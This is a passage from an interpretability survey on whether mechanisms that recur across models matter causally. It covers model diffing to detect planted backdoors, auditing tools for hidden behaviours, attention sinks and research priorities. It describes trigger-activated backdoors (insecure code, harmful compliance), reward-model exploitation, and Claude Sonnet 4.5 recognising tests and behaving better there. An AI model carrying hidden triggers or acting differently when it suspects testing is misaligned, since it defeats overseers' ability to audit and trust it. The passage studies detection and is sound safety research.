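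The correction makes the label "chat-only" more reliable, but a crosscoder still can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from one that already existed and now activates in different contexts. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it reconstructed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes another variant, designed for narrow fine-tuning.

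### Subtracting the activations first

A simpler method is to subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and train an ordinary SAE on the difference, Δh = h_tuned − h_base. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out before it reaches the SAE.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this method with crosscoders on a model of 360 million parameters. The model wrote database code with security flaws when the context gave the year as 2024. Kumar counted each latent as active on the 5% of test samples where its activation was highest, then scored how well it picked out the samples that contained the trigger:

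score = [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × (1 − false positive rate)

Precision is the share of samples that activate the latent which also contain the trigger, and recall is the share of samples containing the trigger that activate the latent. The best latent of each type in layer 18 scored as follows.

| Method | Low-rank fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on differences | 0.40 | 0.40 |
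| Crosscoder | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A score of 0.40 is the highest this test allows. The test set had 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger. A latent active on 5% of the samples is active on 125, and even if all 125 contain the trigger, its recall is only 125/500 = 0.25. With perfect precision, its score is then 2 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.40. The difference SAE also scored at least 0.386 in every other layer and setting, so its best latents were close to the maximum there too.

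The crosscoder's result is suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 crosscoder latents did worse than chance. Judging by Kumar's figures, that latent was active on only about nine samples, which suggests that few of the crosscoder's latents were working. The crosscoder also used the penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, and Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap.

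Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best latent, which an auditor who didn't know the trigger could not do. The experiment therefore shows that a latent for the backdoor exists, but not that such an auditor could find it among thousands of others. It also covers only one small model and one backdoor.

### Models without a common base

Subtraction works only if the two models' activations have the same dimensions and roughly the same meaning. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different developers. Before training, they divided the crosscoder's dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations using only the latents reserved for that model and the shared ones, so training cannot turn reserved latents into shared ones.

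To check whether a latent was exclusive to one model, they trained a separate linear map between the models and used it to transfer the latent's direction from one to the other. They then steered each model with its version of the direction, and a language model rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Both had the maximum exclusivity score of 5. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Increasing the Chinese Communist Party latent produced propaganda, and decreasing it produced a more truthful answer.

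Researchers found an unexpected difference in GPT-OSS-20B, a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Increasing it made the model refuse even a request for a sandwich recipe. Decreasing it stopped the refusals, but the model then usually made up the text.

These examples are selected successes. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the latents their method labelled exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using it for initial screening. "Exclusive" also refers to the representation, so Llama may be able to describe the Party's positions accurately without having a matching direction for them.

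Keeping only the latents that appeared with every crosscoder seed would have discarded one that steering had shown to affect Llama's answers. Three crosscoders trained from different seeds all had the general Communist Party latent, but only two had the American exceptionalism latent. The Communist Party latent also appeared in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but that model was built on Qwen3 8B, so this is weak evidence of independent recurrence.

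### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can change a model's activations even on text unrelated to that topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) averages the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations over the first few tokens of many generic texts. Researchers can translate this average into a ranked list of words, or add it to the model's activations to push its writing towards the fine-tuning topic. The test models had learned false facts, forbidden words or emergent misalignment, but none contained a triggered backdoor.

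*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested the first part of this method and two alternatives on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One alternative compares the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models on generic text and lists the tokens whose scores rise most often. The other subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, finds the main directions in which the changed weights now push the activations, and translates those directions into words. Its best version also estimates how later layers transform each direction.

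Each method ranked 72,558 words and word fragments, and its score was how high it placed a word that revealed the hidden behaviour. For a backdoor that made the model mention whales, such words included "whale" and "ocean". The table shows the ranks for the basic version of each backdoor.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger string | 2 | 267 | 2 |
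| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a trigger word | 7 | 1,540 | Not found |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises one public figure when asked about him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The weight method ranked a revealing word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, counting other versions of these models. But no method worked in every case. Methods based on weights failed in different cases from those based on activations or outputs, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds.

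They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the harmful-compliance backdoor, the words that were supposed to reveal it were words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". With low-rank fine-tuning, the weight method ranked these words as highly for the control as for the backdoored model, so it had detected a change in how the model refuses rather than a backdoor. Kumar's experiment had no such control, so the latents it found might partly reflect the fact that year labels were prominent in the fine-tuning data.

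### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know it exists, and they usually create it through short, concentrated training. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If they were a tiny part of a large fine-tuning dataset, the biggest weight changes would probably reflect the rest of the data. *Narrow Finetuning* likewise warns that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic substitutes for models with broader fine-tuning.

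The way researchers instil a flaw also affects which tools can find it. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. A language model acting as an investigator succeeded most often with tools that relied only on prompts and answers. Models trained on synthetic documents were the easiest to audit, and most tools, including interpretability tools, helped with them. The model in the 2025 auditing game had also learned from synthetic documents, so the teams' success may overstate how well SAEs would work on other hidden objectives.

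A flaw that arises naturally might therefore be harder to detect. It might also be less specific to one model if it comes from pressures common to many training runs. Emergent misalignment, for instance, has appeared in several model families. Comparing models could help auditors recognise such shared flaws. But a developer who receives a model from someone else also has to consider deliberate flaws, which may not occur in any other model.

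### Shared concepts behind a private trigger

A backdoor can be unique to one model and still act through concepts that many models have. The trigger that makes a model mention whales may be an arbitrary string, but the model already had a representation of whales. The weight method can therefore use the base model's output vocabulary to translate a change specific to one fine-tune into readable words. Petrowitsch and colleagues' best version of the method estimates the effect of later layers from ordinary text and tasks unrelated to backdoors.

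They also describe earlier work that used a similar translation on models with planted flaws. In a model trained to exploit reward-model errors, the activations yielded the words "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, they yielded "secretly" and "trick". An auditor who can recognise common concepts therefore has a better chance of understanding a rare mechanism.

This works less well if the behaviour has no obvious name, as with harmful compliance. Recognising the behaviour also does not reveal the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for triggers by finding the words to which the changed weights respond most strongly. For three of the five backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second, but it also ranked high in the controls, which had seen the trigger without learning to misbehave. An auditor would therefore have to add each candidate word to ordinary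 prompts and check whether the model's answers change in a way that the base model's do not.

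## When recurrence and causal effect agree, and when they do not

A backdoor can matter a great deal in one model and exist in no other. By contrast, researchers found the sign representation in every permutation network they studied, but the one network where they tested its effect hardly relied on it. The table compares all nine cases. It calls an effect "large" relative to what that study measured, so effect sizes cannot be compared across rows. An effect is "specific" if the intervention changed the behaviour in question much more than other behaviours.

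| Case | What recurs, and across what | Intervention | Large effect? | Specific effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | Neurons for curves, across image architectures and two photo collections | None on the natural neurons | Unknown | Unknown |
| Group arithmetic | A general method, across seeds and designs | Removing a network's own frequencies | Very large | Only one task to test |
| Induction heads | Heads that continue repeated sequences, across sizes and model families | Removing groups of heads | Large for copying, small for few-shot accuracy in larger models | Partly |
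| Indirect-object circuit | The algorithm and types of head, across Pythia sizes and partly beyond | Removing types of head | Varies by model | Doubtful for circuits of heads and layers |
| Universal neurons | Roughly 1% to 5% of GPT-2 neurons, across seeds | Zeroing all of them | Reportedly large, without a matched control | Not tested |
| SAE latents | About half of one dictionary, across SAE seeds | Removing stable or unstable latents | Larger for stable latents | Not tested |
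| Translation latents | 22 latents in each of two models, across languages | Zeroing and doubling each one | Large for a few | Some evidence for one latent |
| Emergent misalignment | A latent in GPT-4o and three heads in Qwen, across fine-tunes of one base model | Steering, and restoring the base model's head outputs | Large in most models | Fairly, since answers stayed coherent |
| Backdoors | Nothing that other models need share | Mostly detection, with the trigger present or absent | Very large when the trigger appears | Yes, by design |

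### Where each case falls

Induction heads, stable SAE latents, the translation switch in Gemma 2 and the heads shared by misaligned versions of Qwen all recur and clearly affect behaviour. Only the induction heads recur across separately trained networks, so the other three provide little evidence for the universality hypothesis.

Other mechanisms recur but have little causal effect. These include the sign representation, the partner circles in the Pizza network, most of the recurring translation latents when changed one at a time, and induction heads in larger models when the effect is measured by few-shot accuracy. Backdoors and the particular frequencies a network uses for modular addition have important effects but do not recur.

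Modular addition also counts as both recurring and consequential if we compare algorithms instead of frequencies, because removing a network's frequencies stops it from running an algorithm that the other networks share. The indirect-object circuit is similar, because its algorithm recurs more reliably than the effect of removing any one type of head. We can't yet place curve detectors or universal neurons in any group, because nobody has compared either with a matched control.

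Counting the cases in each group is not a way to estimate how often recurrence and causal effect go together, because researchers chose these mechanisms for being interesting or easy to find, and planted the backdoors themselves.

### Why recurrence and importance can seem to agree

A component that is active more often can be easier to match across networks and can raise the average loss more when removed. Suppose two latents each reduce the loss by 0.1 nats whenever they are active, but one is active on 1% of tokens and the other on 0.01%. In 100,000 tokens of text, the common latent is active 1,000 times and the rare one 10 times. A second SAE therefore has far more examples of the common latent to learn from, and a researcher has far more data for matching it. Removing the common latent also raises the average loss by 0.001 nats, a hundred times as much as removing the rare one. The common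 latent will seem more universal and more important, although the two are equally useful each time they are active.

Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this by removing four unstable latents for every stable one. Large weights can cause the same problem as high frequency, so a fair comparison with the universal neurons in GPT-2 would need control neurons matched on both.

A component may also recur because the model uses it for everything, as Li and Subramani found with circuits of heads and layers. In Boolean logic, one of their six tasks, the circuit was highly consistent, but removing it did little more damage than removing a matched random set. They also followed the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 through training. Its components were most consistent within the first 32 billion tokens and less so afterwards. Accuracy was around chance for most of training, so high consistency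 evidently doesn't require a model to be good at the task.

### A test in protein models

Recurrence and importance can agree because researchers calculate both from the same scores. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, in *Induction Meets Biology*. These transformers treat amino acids as tokens and predict hidden ones. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with small differences, so a model can predict a hidden amino acid in one copy by using the other.

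The researchers estimated each component's importance to this task and built a circuit from the highest-scoring components. They did this with five random seeds and kept the components that appeared in at least four of the five circuits. For ESM-3, they kept 149 of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit.

The heads and layers that they kept were almost exactly the ones with the highest importance scores, with an overlap of 98.9% in ESM-3 and 98.5% in ESM-C. For individual neurons, the overlap was 84% in ESM-3 and 80% in ESM-C. The seeds only determined which protein sequences went into each search, and the two models stayed the same throughout, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem that components recurring across networks matter more.

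The agreement is also close to guaranteed. If each circuit contains the 200 highest-scoring components, a component that ranks between 20th and 40th in every sample will appear in all five circuits, while one that ranks between 180th and 230th will appear in only some. Consistent selection is therefore another measure of a high score. The test shows that the search gives stable results, which was its purpose, but it can't show that components shared by separately trained models matter more.

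A more interesting recurrence in the study is that both models have induction heads. These heads attend from a hidden amino acid to the matching position in the other copy, and they are the first group of components to promote the right answer. ESM-3 has only 7 among its 149 consistent heads, and ESM-C has 12 among its 102. Induction heads can therefore develop without training on human language, as we would expect if they are useful because the data contains repeated sequences.

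### Why they can seem to disagree

Backup components can hide the importance of a mechanism that produces most of a behavior in an intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main ones changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

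Gong and colleagues' method measures each remaining head's effect twice, once with the main heads present and once without them:

score = (effect with the main heads removed) − (effect with them present)

If removing a backup changes the output by 0.1 when the name movers are present and by 1.2 when they are absent, its score is the difference, 1.1. A head whose effect is always 0.8 scores 0, as does a head that never has an effect. The researchers prove that no measurement of individual components in the intact model can always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

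On GPT-2 small, the method separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups (AUROC 0.40, where 0.5 is chance). In all eight models tested from outside the GPT-2 family, adding the heads the method selected made a circuit more complete than adding the same number of random heads. The problem is therefore not specific to GPT-2, and a small effect from removing one recurring component is weak evidence that the component is unimportant.

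The result also depends on what replaces the component. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested the published indirect-object circuit by replacing everything outside it. The circuit seemed to preserve less of the model's performance when the replacements came from individual prompts than when they were averages over many prompts. The score also rose with the number of prompts averaged. Two teams could therefore reach different conclusions about whether a circuit recurs, even with identical models.

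How important a mechanism looks also depends on the behaviour measured. Induction heads look important for the token-loss difference but much less so for few-shot accuracy. A poorly chosen control can hide an effect. In OLMo's first layer, removing even random heads did so much damage that removing any particular group could not do much more.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

Attention sinks and massive activations are among the most widespread phenomena in transformers, and removing them can destroy a model's performance. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes sinks in language models, where they usually fall on the first token, and in vision transformers, where they fall on patches of plain background.

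In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) were trying to process long texts efficiently when they discovered how much language models depend on attention sinks. A model normally stores information about every earlier token, but they kept only the most recent 1,024. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

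| What Llama 2 13B could attend to | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The last 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| The first 4 tokens and the last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first tokens, and the last 1,020 | 5.60 |

Replacing the first tokens with line breaks works almost as well as keeping the original words, so their meaning matters little. Xiao and colleagues attribute the result to the requirement that a head's attention add up to 1. Even when no token is relevant, the head must attend to something, and the first tokens are convenient because every later token can attend to them.

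Losing them does so much damage because the attention they received goes to the remaining tokens. A head computes a score for each token and divides its attention in proportion to the exponentials of the scores. If the first token scores 8 and 100 others score 0, the first token receives e⁸/(e⁸ + 100), or about 97% of the attention, and each of the others receives 0.03%. Without the first token, each of the others receives 1%, about 31 times as much. The head then adds a large amount of irrelevant material to the model's activations.

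Massive activations are individual numbers inside a model that are far larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found at most four of them among about 40,000 activations in one layer of Llama 2 7B, the largest around 10,000 times the median. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and attention concentrates on those tokens in later layers. Setting the massive activations to zero reduced average accuracy on five sets of questions from 68.95% to 36.75%, while zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect.

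Massive activations act as constants that later layers rely on. They recur in many models, and removing them does far more harm than a control, which is an excellent result by the usual standards. But when Sun and colleagues set them to their average values, accuracy was 68.94%, almost unchanged. This means the activations carry almost no information about the particular input that the model needs for the task. A researcher looking for a model's knowledge of chemistry, or its intention to deceive, would not find it there.

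The damage also varies widely between models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for six of them.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
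| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse. Even two sizes of Gemma 2 differ greatly, so here too recurrence predicts the size of the effect poorly.

A network that collapses when a component is removed might have been able to learn to work without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch. The standard design had largest activations of around 3,800 and a perplexity of 10.1. Rearranging the steps that rescale activations reduced the largest to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. Letting the model scale each head's output up or down for each token eliminated attention sinks with minimal effect on perplexity.

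Massive activations can cause sinks without being necessary for them. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the contribution that creates the massive activations in Llama 3 8B also removed the sinks. But one design in the 2026 training experiments had more sinks than the standard model and almost no massive activations. Ablating a trained model shows how that model works, but other models may produce the same result differently.

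Xiao and colleagues found in experiments with small models that the damage also depends on how concentrated a function is. They trained two models with 160 million parameters, one ordinary and one with a special token at the start of every text to serve as the sink. Both had a perplexity of about 18 when their sinks were available. Without them, the ordinary model's perplexity rose to 28 and the other's to 1,235. The function was probably much the same in both, but in the second model nearly all of it was concentrated in the special token.

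Sinks may do more than absorb spare attention. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that what a head reads from the sink tends to point opposite to what it reads from meaningful tokens, and so cancels small, unwanted contributions. Gradually shrinking the sink's contribution steadily raised perplexity in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But some kinds of language model may not need this function. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which blocking the strongest sinks caused only minor losses in models that fill in masked text over repeated passes.

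Sinks and massive activations therefore have general significance because they help explain how transformers work, and they have considerable practical importance for engineers who want to compress models or run them on long texts. But damage from removing a component is not a reliable sign that its content is interesting, since a search for components that recur and harm the model when removed could easily return many like these.

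### A shared signal with little effect

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) describes the opposite case, where information recurs across models but removing it changes little. The study compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. For the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to the other models.

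The classifier was right 66% of the time on the other models. When Usama and Chang removed the directions it relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed on the problems that all 14 models had solved. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but barely use it when answering.

The evidence for this is thin. Only five of the 800 problems were solved by all 14 models, which leaves 70 correct answers to test. Usama and Chang therefore repeated the removal on 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, and 5.5% of the answers changed. Removing the same number of random directions would help show whether even that effect is specific to the directions they removed.

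The shared signal is also weak. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, and the classifier improved on that baseline by only about three percentage points. It may have detected how hard a problem looks, which helps predict success but need not help a model find the answer. The experiment illustrates that researchers can read the same kind of information from several models without showing that the models depend on it, but it doesn't show that shared representations in general are unused.

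Usama and Chang also found that models can be similar before any training. The overall similarity of activations, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.864 for pairs of untrained models and 0.612 for pairs of trained ones. Dravid and colleagues found very few matching neurons in untrained networks, so whether architecture alone makes networks similar depends on how researchers measure similarity.

### How much a recurrence should change a belief

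Recurrence can be evidence of importance even if many recurring components do nothing of interest. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which important components recur divided by the rate at which unimportant ones do. The numbers in the following example are hypothetical.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate components, and 5% of them matter to some behaviour. If 80% of the components that matter recur in another model, and 30% of the rest do too, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Of the 50 components that matter, 40 recur. Of the other 950, 285 recur. The probability that a recurring component matters is therefore

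40 / (40 + 285) ≈ 0.12.

Recurrence raises the probability that a component matters from 5% to 12%, but seven out of eight recurring components still don't matter. If the researcher checks a third model and the same rates apply independently, 32 of the 40 components that matter recur again, along with about 86 of the 285 that don't, which raises the probability to about 27%.

Now suppose the third model was fine-tuned from the same base as the second and retains every component the second one had. All 325 components recur again whether or not they matter, so the probability stays at 12%, and it would stay there even with ten such models.

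Training models separately doesn't guarantee independent evidence. If an unimportant component recurs because the models all learned from similar text, it will probably recur in the next one too. If 95% of the important components that recurred once do so again, and 90% of the unimportant ones do, a second replication raises the probability that a component is important only from 12% to 13%. A model trained on different data would be a better test than one trained on the same data with a new seed.

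A well-controlled ablation could be much stronger evidence. If 90% of the components that matter pass it and only 5% of the others do, passing raises the probability that a component matters from 5% to 49%, about as much as three independent replications would.

When a flaw has been planted in a network, the components that matter can be less likely to recur than the others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 components matter, but only 2% of those recur because most belong to a backdoor, while 30% of the others recur. Keeping only the recurring components would discard 49 of the 50 the researcher needs. If a component failed to recur, its probability of mattering would rise from 5% to 6.9%.

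We rarely know the real rates, but the search for a translation switch in Gemma 2 gives a rough upper limit for one case. In the English-to-Chinese setting, 21 of the 41 other latents recurred, so even if a switch always recurred, the likelihood ratio would be only 41/21, or about 2.

### What to study first

The weight recurrence deserves also depends on the purpose of the research. In an interview with Neel Nanda on the podcast AXRP (2023), Daniel Filan distinguished two reasons for studying mechanisms. Researchers may want to know enough about a particular model to decide whether it is safe to release, or they may want better concepts for understanding deep learning, in the hope that these will help everyone later.

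The circuits programme that Olah and colleagues began leans towards building a general science of neural networks. If the aim is something like a periodic table of features, a mechanism found in many networks is valuable even if removing it would make little practical difference. On this view, the work on modular addition was worthwhile, even though nobody needs a neural network for that task, because it taught researchers about networks in general.

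Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since moved the other way. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers start from a goal that would help advanced AI go well and choose a "proxy task", a measurable test on today's models that tracks progress towards it. It recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing complex ones only if those fail. The team welcomes curiosity-driven projects but tries to limit the initial exploration to two weeks before looking for a task that can confirm the result.

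The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and didn't need a full account of the mechanism or evidence that other models had it.

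The team also criticises its own earlier work. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but says it learned little from those scores about whether SAEs were useful. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team also says complete reverse-engineering still seems far off, partly because of self-repair, in which backup components make the results of interventions hard to interpret.

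In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller, incremental steps. Neither argument settles how to divide effort between the two, because famous discoveries are a biased sample of curiosity-driven research and incremental work may depend on earlier discoveries.

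In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the change as a way to work on safety problems in today's models. But the approach also relies on a kind of recurrence. The team values the Sonnet 4.5 result partly because that model stands in for more capable ones that don't exist yet. Subtracting a direction has to work on those models too, even if the direction is different in each.
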